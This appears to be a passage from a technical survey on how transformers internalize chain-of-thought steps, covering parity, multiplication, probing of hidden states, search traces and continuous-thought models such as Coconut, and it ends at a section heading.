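Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, propose that how hard a step is to skip depends on how many inputs the model has to consider jointly. A target has an interaction of order r if it depends on r inputs together and no smaller set of them reveals anything about it. The usual example is parity, in which every input is 1 or −1 and the target is the product of a few inputs that the model has to identify. The product x₂x₄x₆x₈ has order 4, because a single unknown factor can flip its sign. Writing down x₂x₄ and x₆x₈ first splits the problem into three products of order 2.

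For a simplified transformer with one attention layer, Li and colleagues prove that the training signal that identifies the right inputs shrinks in proportion to m^(−r), where m is the input length and r is the order. The number of examples needed to distinguish this signal from noise grows roughly as m^(2(r−1)). For 16 inputs, ignoring constant factors, this is 256 examples at order 2 and about 17 million at order 4. Omitting the intermediate products therefore makes the answer far harder to learn, unless the hidden states already contain them.

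Some steps are easy to skip because a model can replace them with a simple association. For example, it can learn to connect the Louvre with Europe without first naming the city and the country. Li and colleagues call such problems reducible. Their statistical analysis suggests that most common-sense questions are reducible and most mathematics problems are not, although mathematics datasets also contain some simple correlations that a model could exploit. This may partly explain why Mistral 7B kept some but not all of its accuracy on the word problems.

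Li and colleagues tested the theory by replacing the written products in 16-bit parity with placeholder tokens. The more steps they replaced, the longer training took, up to 314,000 updates. Adding an objective that made the placeholders encode the missing products cut this to at most 33,400. On Boolean logic puzzles told as short stories, a similar objective raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-4B from 78 to 95 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when the steps were written out.

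Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning through Internalization* that gradually deleting the written steps can overcome the same obstacle for parity. Their simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write the running parity after each relevant bit, and training then deletes these results from the left. Once the model can compute the parity of three relevant bits directly, it has to find only one more bit to get the parity of four. It never has to find all the relevant bits at once from answers alone, which is computationally hard.

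The finished network adds up all the relevant bits in one attention operation, and a built-in function checks whether the total is odd. This algorithm differs from the sequence of steps the network used to write, but it gives the same answer as those steps would for every possible input.

Tsilivis and colleagues found signs of the same thing in ordinary transformers, which they trained to keep a running total modulo n, like the hour on a clock. Training on answers alone failed, but gradually deleting the written steps often worked on sequences of up to 25 additions, and for some values of n even with a single layer. For a fixed number of parameters, making the network wider helped more than making it deeper, which would be surprising if the network had learned to perform the written steps in successive layers.

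When the test sequences came from a different distribution than the training sequences, accuracy fell as more of the written steps were removed. Models that still wrote their steps lost little accuracy.

A gradual schedule may not be necessary. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained models from the start on a mixture of all trace lengths, with a hint about how much to write. These models learned to answer directly, but they did better on unfamiliar data when given the hint to write all the steps. Dualformer's method is similar: the model is trained on traces of different lengths, and a control token selects the direct answer.

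### Removing steps when the task needs search

Path-finding can be hard in the way the theory describes. On the star graphs of Xu and colleagues, a model has to combine all the edges that link the start to the goal. Gradually deleting the written steps raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy on nine-digit multiplication from 0.00 to 0.99, but it helped Xu and colleagues' small transformer only on graphs with two branches, where the model can find the right branch by ruling out the other.

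Dualformer more directly tests what happens when a written search is removed, because its traces, unlike those discussed above, include failed branches. Its fast mode gives good evidence that training with such traces improves direct answers. It gives weaker evidence about how the model finds those answers, because even in this mode the network can keep computing while it writes the route.

### Why better answers do not reveal the method

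Learning to write A* traces could improve a network's direct answers even if it doesn't search internally to produce them. To write a "create" line, a network has to represent which squares are open, which are next to each other and how far each is from the start. Representing these facts well would help it choose a route by any method, including a direct heuristic.

Written steps may also help training by supplying easy problems that prepare the network for harder ones. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) repeated Brinkmann and colleagues' tree experiment and found that the network learned to predict nodes near the goal before those further away, and solved short paths before long ones. Without the written path, the same architecture reached 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, but only because the program that generated the trees had left a statistical clue to the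 answer. With the clue removed, accuracy was 50 to 60 per cent. The six-layer network could have used backward chaining in both versions of the task, but it learned to do so only when trained on written paths.

A hidden search would also raise accuracy, so it cannot be distinguished from these other explanations by accuracy alone. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a network that applied the same layers repeatedly. Its attention could follow only the edges of the graph, so information travelled one step per round. Yet one version, trained to give the right answer after every round, was 65 to 70 per cent accurate on 12-step paths after a single round. It could not have connected the start to the goal by then, so it was probably using cues such as how densely connected the graph was.

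Models can also reach high accuracy by relying on different cues. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained small transformers to decide which of two vertices could be reached from a start. One model wrote out the path before answering, and another produced only meaningless pause tokens. Both were highly accurate on graphs like those in training but did much worse on longer paths. Cheng and Zhang then moved edges around without changing the correct answer. The pause-token model's accuracy depended heavily on how many edges led into each of the two candidates. The model that wrote the path was barely affected by this, but when the edges around the start's neighbours changed, it often chose the wrong first step and then the wrong answer.

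## Can the removed steps be found in the hidden states?

Several groups have looked inside networks that no longer write their steps, and the most detailed account concerns multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a transformer that had learned to multiply two four-digit numbers through stepwise internalization, a training method that gradually deletes the written steps.

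The network has only two layers, with four attention heads in each. It trained from scratch on 80,800 problems and then got all 1,000 test problems right. The same network trained on problems and answers alone got under 1 per cent right, as did a network with 12 layers, although about four in five of their individual digits were correct. (The pretrained GPT-2 Small had managed 29 per cent in Deng, Choi and Shieber's experiments.)

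### Two ways to multiply 12 by 34

The written steps follow the method taught in schools, which multiplies the first number by each digit of the second and adds the resulting rows. For 12 × 34, the rows are 48 and 360, and their sum is 408. For longer numbers, the trace also includes running totals of the rows.

Working column by column gives the same answer. Counting digits from the right, 12 has a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1, and 34 has b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. The total for column k, before any carrying, is

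sₖ = the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

Adding the carry from the previous column gives the running value

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

The last digit of ĉₖ is the answer's digit in that column, and the rest is the next carry, rₖ.

| Column | Products | sₖ | Carry in | ĉₖ | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
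| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Both methods use the same four products: 8, 4, 6 and 3. The trace groups them by the digit of 34 they come from, and the column method groups them by place value. This example can't distinguish the methods, because neither row involves a carry, so the columns of 48 + 360 add up to 8, 10 and 3, the same totals as in the column method. For 17 × 34, the rows are 68 and 510, whose columns add up to 8, 7 and 5, while the column method has running values of 28, 27 and 5. A network that holds the value 27 as it writes the 7 in 578 is not adding finished rows.

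### Column values inside the network

Bai and colleagues first changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured how the network's scores for each answer digit changed. Even the lowest digit of a number can affect the highest digit of the product. For example, 12 × 34 is 408, but 17 × 34 is 578. The internalized network showed the dependencies that multiplication requires. In the directly trained network, the scores for the middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to the lower digits of the problem.

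They then trained a linear probe to read ĉₖ from the second layer just before the network wrote digit k. For columns 2 to 6, the probe's errors were much smaller on the internalized network than on the directly trained one. The probe may have computed part of ĉₖ itself, because ĉₖ is mostly a sum of products and a linear probe could add up products that the network had only stored separately. But the probe could have done the same addition on the directly trained network, where its errors were much larger, so the internalized network must have combined information that the other had not.

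The attention patterns suggest how. In the first layer, each head attends to just one digit from each number, and the position where it does so stores that pair. When the network later writes an answer digit, the second layer attends to the few positions that hold the pairs it needs. For the digit in column 2, Bai and colleagues traced these:

| Position the second layer reads | Digit pairs stored there | Used for |
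|---|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ | column 2 |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ | column 2 |
| c₀, the first answer digit | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ | the carry from column 1 |

They are less sure how a₀b₀ enters the computation, but it has little influence on this digit. The storage positions play much the same role as the register tokens in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network.

Bai and colleagues describe the stored items as products, but a head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted average of their vectors, αA + (1 − α)B. This average identifies the two digits but does not multiply them, so a later nonlinear step, probably in an MLP, must do the multiplication. Bai and colleagues report no probe for the individual products.

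The network also places the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism in its last hidden state, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A few waves with periods that divide ten reproduce this arrangement almost exactly. Such waves have the same value at 7 and 27, which would suit a network that needs only the last digit of a column value. The directly trained network shows no obvious pattern of this kind.

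Bai and colleagues intervene on the input by changing digits, but they report no ablation or patching of the hidden states. Their account is therefore less well supported than Brinkmann and colleagues' account of backward chaining, which is based on swapping the outputs of individual heads.

### Did the network keep the written procedure?

The network probably learned a different procedure that uses the same products. To write the digit in column 2, it gathers three pairs that belong to three different rows of the trace, and nothing in the attention patterns corresponds to a finished row or a running total. A two-layer network would also have little room to compute four rows and add them one after another. Probing for the rows themselves would test this more directly, but Bai and colleagues do not report such a probe. Deng and colleagues anticipated this kind of outcome in 2023, when they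 suggested that a model trained without visible steps might "develop its own internal reasoning process".

A further experiment taught the same two-layer network to multiply without any written steps. Bai and colleagues attached small linear predictors to two heads in the second layer and penalized their errors in predicting ĉₖ:

loss = answer loss + λ × mean squared error in ĉₖ

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The network reached 99 per cent accuracy. Its attention formed a similar tree of stored pairs, although one head also attended to all the necessary digits at once. Since the penalty specified the column values, it is unsurprising that this network worked by columns. It is more informative that the network trained on rows ended up looking like it.

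Without the penalty or the written steps, the network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the digit in column 2, but never columns 3 to 6. It evidently had enough layers for the task but lacked a training signal that connected distant digits. The written rows seem to have supplied that signal without determining the final procedure. A planner trained on A* traces could benefit in the same way, by learning distances and connections from the traces and then finding routes by some other method.

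Even a complete account of how the network multiplies would not show whether backtracking survives, because multiplication has no branches to reject. In 12 × 34, for example, all four partial products contribute to 408.

### Intermediate results that appear layer by layer

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024) found a pattern closer to the written order. A typical problem was E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, followed by "What is the value of A?" The values, in order, are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. Yu compared a version of Mistral-7B that had internalized the steps of grade-school word problems with Qwen2.5-72B, which had no such training and was only told to answer directly. Yu trained a probe for each value at every layer, using the last token of the prompt.

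In Mistral, each value began to emerge once the probe could read the one before. This happened in later layers when problems were longer. The second value began to emerge at layer 20 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the last two values had not emerged by the final layer. In Qwen, probes could read the first and last values but hardly any in between, especially in longer problems.

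| Steps | Mistral, equations in order | Mistral, order reversed | Qwen, equations in order | Qwen, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 99.8% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 83.2% | 41.9% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 65.2% | 14.9% |

Yu concludes that the trained model calculates step by step and that the prompted one may be guessing from experience. The result for Mistral is good evidence that intermediate values can appear in order, but without interventions it does not show that the answer depends on them. The result for Qwen is weaker evidence because Qwen could have worked out D at the end of the line that defines it, where Yu did not probe. The two models also differ in size and training, so a better comparison would probe Mistral before and after internalization.

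Reversing the order of the equations removed the intermediate values from Mistral's hidden states and cost it most of its accuracy, even though the arithmetic was unchanged. What Mistral had learned depended on the equations being in the right order. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), where models often treated subtraction as if the order of its terms did not matter.

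The removed steps can also map neatly onto layers. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the parity task described earlier, with inputs of 1 or −1. The written steps form a tree. The model first writes the products of pairs of inputs, then multiplies those products in pairs. Training replaces one level of the tree at a time with zeros, so that the positions remain available for computation.

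At each of these positions, attention averages the two values to be multiplied, and a fixed function converts that average into the product. Unequal values average to 0, which the function maps to −1. Equal values average to 1 or −1, and the function maps both to 1. Huang and colleagues proved that training can assign one level of the tree to each layer. In a four-layer network trained on parities of 16 inputs, each layer's attention concentrated on the correct pairs for its level, and accuracy reached 100 per cent.

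This network kept the written steps in their original order, but its design made this much more likely. Huang and colleagues had fixed which positions each layer could update, so that each layer handled one level. Tsilivis and colleagues also taught a one-layer network parity by removing its written steps, but it ended up adding all the relevant inputs in a single operation. The network's architecture, as well as its training, can therefore affect what remains of a written procedure.

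### Readable values need not come from the trace

A network can develop readable intermediate values without ever seeing written steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found this while studying CODI. In this method, a single network learns both to write out its steps and to answer after feeding a few of its own hidden states back to itself in place of text. Their problems consisted of a chain of updates,

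sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. The xₜ are given in the problem, s₁ equals x₁, and the answer is the last s.

With two updates, the intermediate value s₂ was readable in all six hidden states that the network fed back. Liang and Pan then replaced hidden states with ones from a problem that had a different s₂ but the same final input. Replacing the state at the marker just before the six switched the answer to that of the other problem 90 per cent of the time. Replacing the sixth state never did, so a probe there would have found a value that no longer determined the answer.

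With four or more updates, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Giving the network up to 20 fed-back states did not reliably change this, even for chains of 31 updates. Liang and Pan explain the result by how much the earlier values still affect the answer. For example, multiplying by 25 modulo 50 gives 0 if the previous value was even and 25 if it was odd, so everything else about that value is lost. By their formula, about 59 per cent of the possible multipliers for modulus 50 lose some information. With modulus 41, which is prime, no multiplier loses information, so the network had to keep track of the whole chain. Its accuracy was 9 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for modulus 50, and the intermediate values were no longer readable. Models that wrote their steps scored 100 per cent with both moduli.

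This result is a reason to doubt that abandoned branches would remain in the hidden states after internalization. Once a search has ruled out a branch, its details no longer affect the plan. If training keeps only what the answer depends on, the network may represent that a branch was ruled out but not the steps that led there, or it may never explore the branch at all.

Liang and Pan also tested where the readable values came from. When they removed both the training on written steps and the objective that matched the two modes' hidden states, the late intermediate values were no longer readable. But in a separate three-layer network trained only on answers, every intermediate value was readable, each at the position of the next input. A five-layer version showed little or no sign of these values. A study of internalized search therefore needs a comparison model trained only on solutions,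 because the readable states in a trace-trained model might have developed without the traces.

Learning to write steps can also leave readable structure in hidden states that the model was never trained to reason with. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports this for arithmetic, in a model that was trained only on written steps and then had its hidden states fed back as input. For word problems, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that written steps mostly influence the next step, whereas the influence of fed-back states often skips intermediate steps. Even when intermediate values can be read from the hidden states, the computation does not necessarily follow the order of the written steps.

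Patching can make a single hidden state seem to contain the whole solution. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from runs with written steps into runs where the prompt asked only for the answer. They used ordinary language models that had not internalized any steps. Llama-3.1-8B solved 8.7 per cent of word problems directly, but at least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5 per cent of the problems.

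That figure counts a problem as recovered if any one of many patches works, with patches taken from every written token and about half the layers. Patches from the first quarter of the written steps worked best, although most of the solution had not yet appeared in the text, and patched models often wrote out their reasoning. Some patches may therefore have worked by switching the model back to writing steps. Still, the patched content mattered, since random vectors of the same size worked in only about a fifth of the cases where the real patches had succeeded.

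### What a probe for abandoned branches would look for

None of the tasks above has a wrong branch. To find out whether a search survives, researchers would have to take a planner trained on search traces, make it answer without writing one out, and probe its hidden states for the parts of the search that its answer omits. No published study appears to have done this.

Su and colleagues' Dualformer is a natural model to probe because it learned from A* traces and, in fast mode, outputs a plan with no trace. The "create" and "close" lines in Lehnert and colleagues' traces supply the labels a probe would need. The table shows these labels for the five-edge graph used earlier, where the plan is S B D G.

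| Quantity to probe | Label on the example graph | How a probe could succeed without a search |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned states | A, explored but not in the plan; C, found but never explored | The network recognizes dead ends from the map |
| Costs | For C, g = 2 and h = 2 | The probe works out h from the vertex and the goal |
| Frontier membership | B and C after A* explores A; C and D after it explores B | The network represents only each vertex's distance from the start |
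| Order of expansion | S, A, B, D, G | The network orders vertices by distance |

A probe for any of these might succeed using only information about the maze's layout. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) describes linear probes that recovered the layout of a maze from a single hidden state in a model's second layer. Information like this would help any method of finding a route, and a strong probe could use it to work out which squares A* would have explored.

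One remedy is to test whether the probe can tell apart two squares at the same distance from the start and from the goal when A* explored only one of them. The test should use mazes the probe has not seen. If A* broke ties at random, some squares would have no single correct label, so the test should use a fixed tie-breaking rule or only squares that A* explores in every run or in none.

The same probes should be run on a solution-only model and on one trained with traces from the wrong mazes, like those of Valmeekam and colleagues. If they work equally well on all three models, the abandoned states are not a remnant of the written search. The probes should also read the hidden states before the planner commits to a branch, which on the example graph means before it writes B. For Dualformer, they should also cover the encoder, because it processes the whole maze before any of the plan appears.

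Order of expansion is probably the most informative of the four quantities. In the networks of Kim, He and colleagues, which merge sets of reachable vertices, a probe could find that A does not lead to the goal even though the network never explored A before B. Cheng and Zhang define the frontiers that a search along all branches at once would produce:

F₀ = {start},  F_{d+1} = all vertices one edge beyond F_d

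On the example graph, the breadth-first levels are {S}, {A, B}, {C, D} and {G}. A network that searched level by level would represent A and B together, then C and D. Depth-first search would instead reach C before B. The parallel pattern seems more likely in a planner that writes no trace, given how many layers Xu and colleagues calculated a serial search would need.

Training two planners on different searches of the same problems would show whether the order in which states become readable across the layers comes from the traces. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable data in the form of puzzles about converting resources, each with a breadth-first and a depth-first trace. A four-billion-parameter model trained on both kinds, without labels, could write a valid search of each kind for 94.5 per cent of test problems,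 but it still wrote its traces in full. The next step would be to train one planner on each kind, remove the traces, and compare the order in the two planners. If each planner kept the order of its own traces, that would be strong evidence that part of the written procedure had survived. If both showed the same order, training had probably replaced the written procedure with another.

Their error analysis also suggests that tracking visited states is the hardest part of a search to keep. In 24,000 written searches, models of several sizes almost never chose the wrong state to expand next. About 92 per cent of first errors were on lines that had to report whether a state was new or already visited, and most of these lines gave the wrong label. If models make these errors even with the full written record available, they may well do worse without it.

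*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing study of search traces, but it probes a model that still writes out its traces. The model has three million parameters and was trained on A* traces of arithmetic puzzles. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, a search might start with 6 × 75 = 450, write BACK because the target can no longer be reached, and then succeed with 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. Nwadike and colleagues labelled every state by whether the target could still be reached from it, which is the information a backtracking search needs.

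Linear probes could read this property from the model's activations. They could also predict whether the final answer would be right, and their predictions improved as the trace went on. Nwadike and colleagues then tried to improve the model's reasoning by adding the "correct" direction to its activations. In tests on 256 problems, this at best corrected five answers and spoiled three or four. The model may still use the signal, because making a dead end look promising would not reveal the right move and might even stop the model from backtracking when it should. A more informative test would be to make a good state look like a dead end and see whether the model writes BACK.

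An intervention of this kind has worked in a different type of network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a Sokoban-playing recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly. In one level, the network extended a path into a dead end. Negative activation then spread back along that path, and the network found another route. When the researchers forced the activation at the dead end to be positive, the network did not backtrack and tried to connect its path through a wall. This network had no written trace to internalize, and it could reuse its layers for each step of the search. But the case study shows that evidence of an abandoned branch can consist of a path that the network represents, a signal that rejects it, and a different outcome when researchers block that signal.

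## Do continuous thoughts explore several branches at once?

A model can stop writing out its steps and still run the extra forward passes that writing them provided. The CODI networks that Liang and Pan studied do this by feeding their hidden states back in as input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier version called Coconut and calls each fed-back state a continuous thought.

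A written token specifies one next step, but a continuous thought is a vector and could represent several candidate steps at once, which researchers call superposition. A model that worked this way could follow every branch of a search in parallel and would not need to backtrack.

### From written steps to hidden states

Coconut feeds back the last layer's hidden state in place of a token. Training begins with written steps and replaces them from the left, one step per stage, much as Deng, Choi and Shieber deleted tokens. For the route from S to G on the earlier graph, with [t] for a continuous thought, the stages would be:

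```
stage 0:   S→B   B→D   D→G   answer
stage 1:   [t]   B→D   D→G   answer
stage 2:   [t]   [t]   D→G   answer
stage 3:   [t]   [t]   [t]   answer
```

The loss counts only the text that remains, so nothing tells the model what a thought should contain.

Hao and colleagues designed a task called ProsQA to test whether this helps with planning. A problem lists statements about made-up categories, such as "Tom is a terpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus", and asks which of two categories Tom belongs to. Each statement is an edge in a graph, so the answer is the category that can be reached from Tom. The graphs average 23 vertices and 36 edges, with a shortest path of just under four steps. The written steps give only a shortest path, with no failed branches, so if the trained model searches, it cannot have learned to do so from a search trace.

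The table shows how often GPT-2 chose the right category after different kinds of training. Pause tokens are fixed placeholders that add forward passes but carry no result from one pass to the next.

| Training | Correct on ProsQA |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts, introduced in stages | 97.0% |
| Continuous thoughts from the start | 76.1% |
| Steps deleted in stages, nothing in their place | 95.5% |
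| Steps replaced in stages by pause tokens | 96.6% |
| Stepwise internalization | 98.2% |

The model that wrote its steps often followed a path to the wrong category or invented an edge. To see what the continuous thoughts did differently, Hao and colleagues cut them short and made the model continue in words. In one problem, the start had four neighbours. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to one of them, "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different neighbour, "grimpus". Across the test set, the model spread its probability over more candidates after the first thought than after the second. Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several branches open and drops the bad ones as it searches further.

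But a spread of probabilities shows only that the model has not settled on a next step. A model that writes out its steps also produces such a spread before it picks a token. The table gives another reason for doubt. Deleting the written steps in stages worked nearly as well when no continuous thoughts replaced them, so most of the gain evidently came from the gradual removal. Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity may not be what limits models on this task.

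### A set of vertices in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that continuous thoughts can carry out a breadth-first search. They worked out the weights of a two-layer transformer that solves problems like those in ProsQA. Each vertex v has its own direction uᵥ, at right angles to all the others. After c thoughts, the vector is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × the sum of uᵥ over all v in V_c

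where V_c is the set of vertices within c steps of the start and |V_c| is their number. Dividing by the square root keeps the vector's length at 1. The network produces each new thought as follows:

1. In the first layer, attention copies the two ends of every edge to the marker that follows that edge in the prompt.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to each edge whose first vertex is already in the set, and adds the second vertex.
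3. An MLP removes anything with a very small weight and makes the remaining weights equal.

Running this on the S-to-G graph requires a second candidate that S cannot reach. Suppose the prompt also lists an edge X→Y and asks whether S leads to G or to Y.

| Thought | Edges that add a vertex | Set in the vector | Weight of each vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | none | S | 1 |
| t₁ | S→A, S→B | S, A, B | 0.58 |
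| t₂ | A→C, B→D | S, A, B, C, D | 0.45 |
| t₃ | D→G | S, A, B, C, D, G | 0.41 |

An answer marker then compares the last thought with the two candidates. G has a weight of 0.41 and Y has none, so the network outputs G.

This is the same idea as the set merging that Kim, He and colleagues found across layers, except that the set grows by one step per thought. C stays in the set after the search reaches it, and nothing marks it as a dead end. The vector holds vertices rather than paths, so it shows that S leads to G but not that the route goes through B. The network would need further computation to write the plan S B D G.

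The construction needs only as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected vertices. For transformers with a fixed number of layers that write out their steps, the best known method needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of vertices, though Zhu and colleagues did not prove that this many are necessary.

They also trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA problems of three or four steps. It solved almost all of them with continuous thoughts, but about 75 per cent with written steps. At the first thought, the average attention score was 2.12 for edges leaving reachable vertices and 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth thought, the average for reachable edges was 0.29, but it was 2.23 for those on the correct path. The trained network therefore began broadly and narrowed to one path, whereas the construction gives every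 vertex equal weight throughout.

### Why training on one path can leave several open

Surprisingly, the network gave weight to several paths even though the training data showed only one per problem. This is partly because following every branch is easier to learn than choosing the right one. A model that must write a single vertex has to identify which branch leads to the goal or be able to backtrack later, while a model using a continuous thought only has to identify which vertices come next.

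Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, add an explanation based on how training proceeds. They study a number μ that sets how strongly a thought attends to edges leaving its current set. They prove that, in a simplified transformer under mild conditions, μ first rises and then stays bounded. If μ stayed near zero, the network would treat all edges alike and could not expand the set.

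A very large μ would make the network commit to one branch too early. Suppose the example graph also had an edge A→D. After the first thought, two edges would lead from the set to D and one to C, giving scores of 2μ and μ. The softmax function, which usually turns such scores into weights, would give D e^μ times the weight of C, which is about 2.7 times if μ is 1 and 148 times if μ is 5. Bounding μ keeps C's weight from becoming negligible. The proof assumes that the first layer already copies the edges and that the earlier thoughts already hold the right sets.

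The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes this research as showing that models can keep several lines of reasoning in superposition. *MUX* (2026) adds a proof that continuous thoughts can perform an exact breadth-first search when their training targets combine several tokens. Neither the proofs nor the small trained network shows that a pretrained language model uses its continuous thoughts this way.

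### What happens when the thoughts are gone?

To test this, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, used Coconut to fine-tune GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on ProsQA. They then deleted every continuous thought and checked which of the two possible answers had the higher probability. Accuracy stayed at 99.0 per cent for GPT-2 and 100 per cent for the largest SmolLM2 model. The largest drop in any model was 1.0 point, from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports nearly the same for GPT-2, a fall from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, and also finds the breadth-first pattern in a control model that never feeds its hidden states back.

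Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also applied the output matrix to each thought to see which vertices got the most probability. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the first step. In a version that wrote out its steps, the correct next vertex ranked highest at first, and the final answer overtook it only at the end. The thoughts did matter on 17 of 500 test problems, which the model got right with them and wrong without them. On these problems, the final answer held only about 25 to 35 per cent of the probability.

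Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model finds the answer in a single forward pass and then copies it through the thoughts, and they call this a shortcut. The removal test is good evidence that the model does not need its thoughts but does not show how the model finds the answer. GPT-2 has 12 layers and ProsQA's solutions have at most six steps, so the network has enough layers to merge sets of reachable vertices before the first thought. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have internalized the steps this way and that they did not investigate this possibility.

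The model could also be using the cue that Cheng and Zhang's pause-token model relied on, which is that the correct candidate in ProsQA tends to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one. But GPT-2 scored only 76.7 per cent when trained on answers alone, even though the same cue was available, so the cue is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### Small models that do need their thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got a very different result when they trained small transformers from scratch on a version of ProsQA with a 40-symbol vocabulary. These models learned to output the first vertex on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on, but never output a whole path. Removing the thoughts from a two-layer model cut its accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. Its thoughts favoured the correct next vertex but kept substantial weight on competing neighbours, and the favoured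 vertex changed from one thought to the next.

Two-layer models that first learned to write the steps and then switched to continuous thoughts also kept several branches, though with slightly more weight on the correct one. So learning to write a single path does not by itself make a network lose the alternatives. Of the models in these experiments, these come closest to internalizing a written procedure, but the steps they learned to write again contained no failed branches.

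The fall to 13.8 per cent probably overstates how much of the search the thoughts contain. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50 per cent, so the model must often have named another vertex. This would be unsurprising, since its training had taught it to name vertices near the start after few thoughts. The test for fine-tuned models compared only the two candidates, so it could not detect such errors. A fair comparison would score both groups of models the same way.

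The result also varied between runs. Each pair in the table gives the percentage correct with thoughts, then without them. Width is the number of values in each hidden state.

| Layers | Width 768, one run | Width 768, average of three runs | About 15 million parameters, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 / 13.8 | 96.0 / 30.9 | 96.0 / 30.9 (width 768) |
| 4 | 96.2 / 16.0 | 96.9 / 33.2 | 91.8 / 39.7 (width 544) |
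| 8 | 95.2 / 53.0 | 83.4 / 67.9 | 81.6 / 73.2 (width 384) |
| 12 | 91.2 / 34.1 | 71.7 / 54.4 | 72.4 / 70.0 (width 320) |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude from the last column that width matters much more than depth. At the same total size, a model with two wide layers scored 96.0 per cent and one with twelve narrow layers scored 72.4 per cent. But models with twelve layers at the full width of 768 averaged only 71.7 per cent, so narrow layers cannot be the main reason the twelve-layer models did badly. Extra depth seems to have made this kind of training harder.

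A separate experiment on two-layer models gives better evidence that width matters. Their accuracy rose from 67.1 per cent at width 128 to 96.7 per cent at width 768. Zhu and colleagues' construction suggests a reason. It gives every token its own direction in each of three blocks of the vector, so 40 tokens need at least 120 values, plus some for position. A trained network can store its information in fewer values, but the representations of different vertices then interfere with one another.

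The eight- and twelve-layer models also lost much less accuracy on average than the shallow ones when the thoughts were removed. Their final answer appeared early, as it did in the fine-tuned GPT-2. A network with enough layers may find the answer before it produces any thoughts. That could explain part of the difference between the fine-tuned and the small models, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mostly attribute to pretraining.

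### How pretraining favours a single token

They argue that pretraining should teach a language model to resolve any mixture into one choice. Ordinary text has exactly one next token at each position, and the model scores best when it puts nearly all its probability on that token.

To test this, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the language model Pythia-1B inputs that averaged several randomly chosen tokens with equal weight, then measured how widely the model spread its predictions at each layer. The spread fell sharply in the last layers, but it stayed near its maximum in a copy with random weights. Across checkpoints saved during pretraining, the drop grew gradually. This matters for Coconut because it feeds back the hidden state from the last layer, where the predictions narrow. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with Coconut did not remove this narrowing.

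The experiment shows that pretraining narrows a model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the hidden state has lost all information about the other tokens. Random tokens are also a poor substitute for the branches of a search.

A further test used Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training. At each step, it feeds the model an average of token vectors weighted by the model's predictions. In the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B, replacing such an average with its most likely token left the hidden states almost unchanged. But these averages were already close to single tokens, with a typical spread equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely tokens. More convincingly, averages that gave the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight also collapsed towards a single token by the middle layers.

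### Are there really three or four reasoning paths?

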